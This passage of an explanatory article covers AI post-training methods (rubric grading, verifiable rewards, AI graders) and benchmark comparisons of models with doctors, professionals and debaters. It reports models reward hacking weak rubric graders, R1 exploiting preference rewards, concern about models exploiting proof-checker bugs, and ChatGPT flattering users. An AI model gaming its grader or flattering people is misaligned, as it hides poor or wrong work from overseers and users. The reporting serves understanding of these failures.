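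Problems arise when a company mixes the roles. If it wants to know what the public finds offensive but drops workers who disagree with its staff, it will learn what its staff find offensive instead. It may also present its own choices as the public's. Vague instructions have a similar effect. If a company tells workers only to check that an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may apply company policy, another their own conscience and a third their guess at public opinion. Coyne suggests this may explain some of the low agreement between workers.

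On this view, the psychiatrists' dispute has no statistical solution, but the company can settle it. If its guide says that the chatbot must always state that it is an AI, a rating that ignores the rule is a mistake. If the company wants the profession's view instead, it needs far more than three psychiatrists and should keep the spread of their opinions. Coyne recommends separating the questions and collecting labels differently for each, which means running several processes instead of one.

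The workers' role also affects what it would mean for a model to surpass them. A model can be right about a drug dose when most of its raters are wrong, and its answer can be checked against a reference book. On tone, it can surpass the workers only by predicting the company's wishes more consistently than they do. Where the workers have the authority to decide, their verdict is the standard, so a model that reaches a different verdict has not outperformed them.

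## Replacing worker-written answers with rubrics, automatic checks and AI graders

AI companies increasingly train models without having workers grade each answer. In one method, an expert writes a rubric listing what a good answer must contain, and a grading model checks answers against it. In others, software tests whether an answer is correct, or an AI model compares answers using written principles. People do most of their work before training starts, so the model can learn from millions of answers that nobody reads.

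### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A training rubric usually covers one prompt. An expert lists the criteria for a good answer and gives each a weight. A grading model, which is a language model with instructions to mark, reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets. The usual score is:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula puts his total bicarbonate deficit at 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast can harm him.

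The table shows how two invented answers score on a slightly simplified version of the rubric. Answer A works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and warns against correcting everything at once, but shows no working.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
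| Explains why to correct only part at first | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the working | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Notes that the case is severe | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 13 (59%) | 9 (41%) |

Training on these scores would push the model towards answer A, which recommends five times the right dose. The original rubric also deducts a point for ignoring the danger of overcorrection, but that is too little to change the ranking. If the correct dose earned 10 points instead of 5, B would score higher. Someone has to know that the dose matters most and set the rubric's weights accordingly.

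Adding up points also hides differences between answers. An answer with the formula and the right dose scores 10, and so does one with the formula, the working and a remark about severity but no dose. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how hard each criterion is to meet and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. This raised the average score across four tests by 1.7 points.

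Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 health questions, using a different training signal for each copy. They tested the copies on 1,000 other questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
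| An AI grader's overall mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The model trained to copy expert answers performed worst, as expected from the generation-verification gap. An AI model could write rubrics about as useful as the physicians', but only when it had a reference answer to work from, so someone still had to answer the question well first. The test favours rubric training because it also marks answers against rubrics. But rubric training also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% compared with training on the grader's overall mark.

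AI grading costs very little. In *Autorubric* (2026), an AI grader marked every answer in a small training run for about $12, using criteria that experts had prepared. The trained model's score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, though 0.795 was the highest score from ten checks on those prompts.

### How models exploit a rubric

A later Scale AI study, with several of the same researchers, casts some doubt on gains like these. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, and used three much stronger models to check the grader's marks. They looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. On medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of this new credit early in training and 65% by the end. When they used a stronger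 grader in training, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The weak grader often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. It also credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted related points in place of the right one. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a similar failure, where a grader gives a high mark to an answer that lacks the required information.

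A better grader solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three strong models compare a model's answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

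The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might be bloated or subtly wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and did not test the cause by changing the weights. Still, the pattern is familiar, since a model trained on workers' choices learns to write longer answers for much the same reason.

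### Learning by trial against a checker

For some tasks, software can check the result, so a company needs no grading model. Researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward. The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained it from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, so no one showed it how to reason through a problem.

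The training software gave the model a question and drew 16 answers. In mathematics, an answer earned 1 if its final result matched the known one and 0 if it didn't. For programs, the software ran tests. The model earned a separate reward for putting its reasoning and its final answer in the right format. The software then compared each answer with the other 15:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

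Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all are in the correct format. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, regardless of the reasoning that led to them.

If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will get at least one right answer in about 15% of groups of 16. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, that falls to about one group in 600. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

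R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it began to check its work and try other approaches. In the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained to copy human reasoning are "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars".

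The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). An earlier version, AlphaGo, first learned to predict moves from human games, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and random moves, played against itself, and learned from who won. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. A similar program trained on human games was better at predicting experts' moves but played worse than AlphaGo Zero.

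Unlike a Go program that starts from random play, R1-Zero started from a base model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Random moves in Go still produce a winner, so the program always has something to learn from, but a program producing random tokens would almost never solve an AIME problem. DeepSeek credits the pretraining with making R1-Zero's first attempts plausible enough to learn from. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that some models improve considerably even when the reward is spurious, which also suggests that part of the gain comes from abilities acquired in pretraining.

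### What people still did for DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the version meant for public use, DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. An AI model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand such examples followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on the AIME. After further training, the finished R1 scored 79.8%.

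The dip is weak evidence that a human style makes reasoning worse, because DeepSeek attributes it to the small number of examples and the model had not yet been trained against a checker. In a cleaner test with a similar result, rewarding the model for keeping to one language made its reasoning easier to read but its performance slightly worse.

People also supplied the questions and the known answers, which limited the training in other ways. About 22,000 of the questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it couldn't reliably check whether they were correct. It says writing also lacks a reliable check, and that for such tasks it used human annotation and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

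Researchers have found rougher checks for some practical tasks. In *RECIPE*, Seminara, Furnari and Torresani (2026) trained models to plan the remaining steps of a job such as cooking a dish or repairing an appliance. Several orders of steps may be right, so they scored each plan without an answer key, by how closely it matched, in sequence, the narration of some video in a collection of 1.2 million. To stop the model from earning credit by repeating earlier steps, they gave a positive reward only if the new steps improved the match enough.

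This worked better than fine-tuning on steps that people had labelled, and the model's plans stayed more varied. But the score measures how closely the plans match what people describe in videos. Nobody has tried to fix an appliance with these plans, whereas a program has to run to pass its tests.

### AI graders guided by principles

An AI model can also take over the worker's job of choosing between answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which Mahmoud and colleagues describe as one origin of rubric training. Anthropic's researchers wrote a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. A model first criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions.

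They then showed a grading model two answers, A and B, along with one of the principles, and asked which answer was better. If the grader gave A an 80% probability, the pair went into training as an 80% preference for A, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4 in the Bradley-Terry formula. The rest was ordinary RLHF, except that AI labels replaced workers' judgements about harm. People still wrote the principles, and workers still compared answers for helpfulness.

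AI labels compare well with workers' labels on some tasks. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one summarising model on AI labels and another on human labels. Human judges preferred the first to a model with no preference training 71% of the time, and the second 73% of the time. More recently, Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three strong graders with human experts in medicine and science. The graders scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement, which is within the range other studies report between human experts.

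An AI grader that matches the typical expert can still be unsafe to train against. A single grader repeats its mistakes more consistently than a crowd of workers does, and training pushes the model toward answers that exploit them. DeepSeek took precautions when it used one of its models to label 66,000 pairs of answers for R1's training on helpfulness. It had the model judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, dropped pairs with close verdicts, and made sure that the winning answers were not longer overall than the losing ones. It still used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because R1 began to exploit them in longer runs.

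### Mathematics by the end of 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek left proofs out of its training data because it couldn't check them. Mathematicians can now check proofs by writing them in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step, and models have become good at writing it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It put the whole result into Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

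On some tests with checkable answers, models now score close to the maximum. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of research-level problems, up from 83.0% for the company's previous model. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, where quality is partly a matter of taste, the score rose only from 47.4% to 50.0%. This contrast fits the idea that models improve fastest where software can mark their work, but other results for the same model do not. The score on DeepSWE, a programming test, rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%, and the model scored just 42.4% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

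On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for prime numbers. He found the proof working with the company's model Claude. Anthropic reported that an earlier attempt by Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis but had produced a lesser result. The new proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more than people have ever written in the language.

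Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked. The formal statement of the hypothesis is in Mathlib, a shared library, and experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the steps.

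No contracted worker could have written this proof or judged it by reading it. RLHF is limited by what raters understand, but that limit doesn't apply here, because the checker can verify the proof even if no one understands why it works. The proof also doesn't resemble what a human mathematician would write. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

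The amount of human help varies widely. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays *Quanta*'s account of Alpöge guiding Claude through months of repeated work. Anthropic reported that when Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year, people contributed no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. But that theorem already had a human proof.

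Automatic checkers can fail too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof-checking software in 2026, which raised the worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. In response to the worry, he wrote a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false result, and the volunteers used it on the Riemann proof.

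### Does human data still matter?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data is reaching its limits as a way to improve AI. They say companies have used up most of the best data, and that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. Also, if people score a model's proposals before anyone tries them, the model isn't rewarded for good ideas that the raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions over long periods, with rewards based on measures such as exam results or heart rate.

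Mathematical results from 2026 show that models have gone far beyond what a rater could recognise in a domain with a reliable checker. They give much less support to the stronger claim that human data no longer matters.

The language models in these examples were first trained on human text, and R1-Zero needed that training to get any answers right. DeepSeek concludes that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, rather than large-scale annotation. AI can help with the first two, as it did by writing rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues and test cases for DeepSeek, but people still have to decide which questions are worth asking and what counts as success. A correct proof is of little use if the statement it proves is badly worded, so the volunteers first checked that the Riemann hypothesis was stated correctly in Mathlib.

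Tone and taste are harder still. In R1's last stage of training, which added preference rewards, its AIME score rose by less than 2 points, while its scores on two tests of what users prefer rose by 25.5 and 16.7 points. Those gains probably overstate the improvement, because AI judges score both tests and DeepSeek had collected its preference labels using the prompt format of one of them. Still, practice against a checker had improved these scores much less than mathematics scores. No automatic check can tell whether a letter of condolence sounds sincere, and an AI grader's judgment of that comes from human writing and ratings.

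Silver and Sutton reply that people can also report results. Someone who has eaten a cake can judge its recipe better than someone who has only read it. Using such reports would keep people involved but give less of the work to contracted raters, who usually see only an AI's answer and not what happens when someone uses it. However, many results arrive late or are misleading. A client may not learn for years that her tax advice was wrong, and ChatGPT began flattering users after OpenAI gave more weight to their immediate reactions in 2025.

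## How trained models compare with human experts

OpenAI and several outside teams have tested models against the kinds of professionals AI companies hire to train them. In medical advice, office work and written persuasion, the best recent models beat the professionals on average. Some of the tests are much fairer to the humans than others, and none covers an entire job.

### Doctors and HealthBench

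OpenAI released the medical benchmark HealthBench in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. A model writes the next reply in a conversation, and GPT-4.1 marks it against a rubric. The doctors wrote 48,562 rubric criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese medical test.

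OpenAI also had doctors take the test. Some wrote replies from scratch, while others tried to improve replies that models had written. The doctors who wrote unaided scored lowest. Doctors' edits raised the scores of replies from September 2024 models, but not of replies from the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1.

Companies pay doctors to correct models' answers, but a model gains from a correction only if it improves the answer. In the editing test, doctors had stopped improving the answers within about seven months. They could still write rubrics, and every HealthBench score depends on the rubrics doctors wrote.

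The measure favours long answers, though. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally reply to medical questions in the style of a chatbot. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test that uses real patients' questions, physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386. Suppose someone writes that one calf has swollen up since a long flight. "That could be a clot, go to A&E now" is excellent advice, but it would miss most of the items on an 11-item rubric that also gives points for explaining clots and asking about breathlessness.

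*ThReadMed-QA* has the opposite bias, because it marks each model against the reply that a physician actually gave. The physician's reply counts as correct by definition, and a model may lose marks for sound advice that the physician didn't think of. An AI judge rated GPT-5 correct on 41.2% of 948 questions, partly correct on 47.5% and wrong on 11.3%. The two tests don't contradict each other, since GPT-5 may well give fuller answers than a busy doctor and still miss the one point the doctor thought worth making.

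### Specialists with unlimited time

A follow-up test, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), gave the doctors better conditions. It used 525 tasks of the kind clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work: getting a second opinion on a patient's care, writing documents and searching medical research. Specialists in the relevant field wrote the human answers, and they could search the web and take as long as they liked. Three or more physicians wrote and revised the rubrics.

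The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the overall scores. ChatGPT for Clinicians is a version of ChatGPT with medical search and other clinical tools.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Specialist doctors | 43.7 |
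| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The choice of tasks probably made OpenAI's models look worse than they would in typical use. No tasks were chosen for being hard for doctors, but Hicks and colleagues over-represented conversations that were difficult for recent OpenAI models, by a factor of about 3.5. About a third of the examples also come from doctors who were deliberately trying to make a model fail.

Other features of the test favour OpenAI. The company built it, and physicians wrote the conversations while using ChatGPT for Clinicians, the product that won. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and also uses it to inform how ChatGPT responds. A high score may therefore partly mean that the model has learned these doctors' preferences, much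 as OpenAI's early summarising model had learned those of its judges.

Rival companies' models had less opportunity to learn that taste, so their scores are a useful check. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3.3 points higher than the doctors, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them, and Grok scored well below them. These results suggest that by spring 2026 the better general models were roughly as good as specialists at these tasks, and OpenAI's clinical product was clearly better.

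In a later comparison, physicians graded the answers instead of an AI. OpenAI asked one group of physicians to write responses to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel of physicians then assessed 3,500 responses by doctors and models. The panel rated responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free ChatGPT users, above the doctors' on every criterion. It also found that the model less often missed a warning sign or failed to ask for context it needed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel knew which responses came from a model.

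OpenAI reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, adjusted for answer length. The adjustment partly addresses the complaint about long replies, but OpenAI lists no doctors' score alongside the model's.

These results are all averages, but patients also need protection from the occasional terrible answer. According to The Decoder, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians before its launch in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated all but about 28 of the responses (99.6%) safe and accurate. OpenAI did not report how often doctors' own answers fail the same check, which readers would need to know to judge whether that rate is good.

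### Professional work judged blind

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI test, covers a much wider range of jobs and doesn't use a rubric. It includes 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real pieces of their work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished product. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

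Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* displays in full a task in which an audio technician has to make a one-page stage plan that a five-member touring band can send to venues. The drummer sings and wants a loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position, and the bass player also plays an accordion, which needs its own connection. The plan has to show every amplifier and microphone, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

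For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beat or tied with the professional's.

The scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 13.7% according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 performance nears human experts across key industries* and 12.4% according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025). In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

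A score above 50% does not by itself show that a model wins more often than it loses, because ties count in its favour. A model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 25% and loses 45% scores 55%, even though it loses more often than it wins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such tests, treats wins alone as a separate measure for this or a similar reason. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, so it almost certainly won more often than it lost. The professional won only 15.1% of comparisons, so the model came out ahead unless ties made up about 70% or more of the total.

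Human professionals graded the original results, but OpenAI's April announcement does not say whether they also graded the new ones. Patwardhan and colleagues had built an automatic grader that agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. A company that tunes its models against such a grader may raise its scores without improving the work, as happened with rubric graders.

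Human grading had its own weaknesses. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Appearance may also have influenced their rankings. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Storyboard18 reports that OpenAI attributed part of Claude's high score to its pleasing graphics. Rankings also record only which piece of work was better, so a narrow loss counts the same as a loss for inventing a client's sales figures.

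The larger limitation is that somebody has already done part of the job before the model starts. The request for the stage plan states where the drummer wants the loudspeaker. On a real tour, the technician has to ask the drummer, notice that the answer conflicts with what the singer wants, and change the plan when the band replaces its bass player. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request contained less context. The researchers also left out work that relies heavily on unwritten know-how, a company's own software or talking to other people. The 84.9% therefore measures how well a model can produce a document once a professional has worked out what it needs.

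OpenAI's model announcements from July and September 2026 give no newer score against professionals. The July announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), replaces the earlier score with GDPval-AA, a ranking that Artificial Analysis runs on the same tasks. Artificial Analysis compares models blind, fixes the rating of one DeepSeek model at 1600, and rates the others by their results. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 1866. If the ratings follow the usual chess formula, it would beat the DeepSeek model in about 82% of comparisons. The ranking includes no human work, so it can't show whether either model is better than a human professional.

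### Longer jobs

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, do less well when the work involves several programs or takes a long time. Agents' Last Exam tests them on long professional workflows in 55 fields. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 53% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, now the best model on the test, scored 59.3% in September.

AutomationBench, which tests multi-step office procedures in simulated business software, is harder. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, and Claude Fable 5.1, the next best model in OpenAI's comparison, scored 31.4%. On OpenAI's internal data science tasks, Astra scored 40.9%.

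These scores are consistent with a small chance of error at each step adding up over a long task. They also change fast. OpenAI's previous flagship model had scored only 18.1% on AutomationBench two months earlier, and developers have released newer models since. OpenAI's tables contain no human scores for any of these tests. An office worker who had never seen the software might fail many of the same tasks, so the results are a better measure of how far agents are from being reliable than of how far they are from matching people.

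### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Chatbots are built for conversation, and the best test comparing them with people at it measures persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal. They then had a text chat, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were chatting with an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

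The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers recruited through Prolific to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's views compared with the control chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

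| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Crowd workers who did best in a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human group in the first row is the most similar to the people who rate chatbot answers for a living, and the AI was almost three times as persuasive as that group. Even the best of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the human groups.

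The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Its lead over the coached debaters did disappear when the researchers made it write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them. Participants also rated this slower version's arguments as weaker, but found it more like a human. As with the sourdough advice, being fast and thorough made the AI more effective and easier to recognise as an AI.

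Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it makes more checkable claims. Its average fell from about 37 claims per conversation to 12 under the restrictions, and across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. This can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters seem to have made fewer than five claims per conversation and were still as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12. The experiment changed the length and speed of messages together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

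Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong. The AI was better than the experts at changing minds, but that is a poor measure of whether it gave people better reasons.

In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to the AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

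Most of these effects faded. When the team contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

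Typing to a stranger is also an unusual way for a canvasser to work, as chat is for a doctor. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, and people are often persuaded by someone they already know. Hackenburg and colleagues tested neither situation. Slowing the AI down made the contest more equal, but a campaign would have no reason to do this, so the unrestricted result is the better guide to text-based campaigning.

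### What a win proves about the training

These contests overcome one objection to the earlier evidence, which was that the Reddit users beaten by OpenAI's summarising model set a low standard. Here the humans were specialists, champions and professionals with long experience, many of them better qualified for the task than a typical contracted worker. The models could not have achieved these results if training by contracted workers had limited them to those workers' level.

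The causes of these results are much harder to identify. Every model in these tests learned from several signals on top of its pretraining, in proportions its developer has not disclosed. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, along with specific training for professional settings. A model that outperformed doctors may have done so mostly because of the contractors' work, with very little help from it, or even despite some harm from it that the rest of the training outweighed.

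Part of the performance does not come from training. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 alone beat the doctors by 4.4 points, and the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians beat them by 15.3. The difference presumably comes from the search tools and instructions around the model, though The Decoder cautions that some of it may reflect how OpenAI built the test. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's score by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work and layout. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead depended on its writing speed, which contractors did not teach it.

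To measure how much the workers contribute to a model's performance, a company would have to train several copies of one base model with different combinations of training signals, then enter each copy in the same contest against the same professionals. OpenAI did something like this on a small scale with its Reddit summaries, but the main InstructGPT comparisons and Gunjal and colleagues' rubric experiment only compared models with each other. Nobody seems to have published the full experiment for a leading model.

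The judging would be affordable. GDPval's method needs nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 for each version of a model. If each comparison takes an hour and judges earn $50 an hour, that costs roughly $100,000, and perhaps several times more with senior professionals. Training several versions of a large model would presumably cost far more than judging them, and a company has little commercial reason to release a version it expects to be worse.

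Without that experiment, the workers' contribution has to be judged field by field. It is probably smallest where software can check the answer, as in the mathematical proofs that no rater could have followed. Software cannot check medical advice this way. A model that learns to ask about a patient's other symptoms before answering may have learned this from medical textbooks and published case notes. The reviews by OpenAI's physicians are another likely source, but OpenAI has not published scores for a version of the model trained without them.

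## What ordinary post-training does to human-likeness

The models that beat doctors and champion debaters had all gone through post-training, the stage at which contracted workers contribute. Post-training tends to make models less like people. When the developers of an open model release both the base model and the finished assistant, researchers can test this by checking which is closer to what people do and write.

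### Predicting 26 million human responses

The largest test uses records of psychology experiments. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to contribute data and assembled Psych-201, which covers 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions and everything the person saw and did. A model that predicts people well has to allow for their mistakes. In one experiment, people press E if a word exists in English and R if it doesn't. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" and accepted "bloodshed", but also rejected "seaplane".

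The researchers gave each model the transcripts and recorded the probability it assigned to each human response. The score is the average loss, calculated as in supervised fine-tuning but used only to evaluate the model. Lower scores mean a closer match to people. The best score, 1.557, came from a base model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. A model would get the same score by giving every human response a probability of 21%. Some of the responses were freely chosen words, which are much harder to predict than a choice between two keys.

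The team compared base models from three families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3) with their post-trained versions, and the base model scored higher on human-likeness almost every time. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. The loss was 0.11 for instruction tuning (teaching a model to follow requests), 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning, and 0.07 for training to handle images.

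These effects are small: researchers conventionally call even 0.2 small. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.14 means that a random response from the base model scores better than one from the reasoning model about 54% of the time. A handful of answers wouldn't be enough to tell the two models apart this way. The finding is convincing because the difference nearly always goes in the same direction, across model families, sizes and kinds of training.

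The loss from instruction tuning also seems to be growing. Across generations of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the average rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the growing loss is not a sign of worse pretraining. But this is one company's series, and other developers may have changed their post-training in different ways.

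Adding facts about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, to the prompt hardly helped. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02.

All these models are open. The companies behind the leading closed chatbots don't release their base versions, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on those chatbots.

### More than excessive certainty

Post-trained models usually concentrate their probability on fewer answers, and this alone could explain the worse scores. Suppose 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose option B. The table shows three models that predict their choices.

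| Model | Probability it gives A | Average loss | How often its favourite matches the person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 70% | 0.61 | 70% |
| Too certain | 95% | 0.93 | 70% |
| Favours the less popular option | 30% | 0.95 | 30% |

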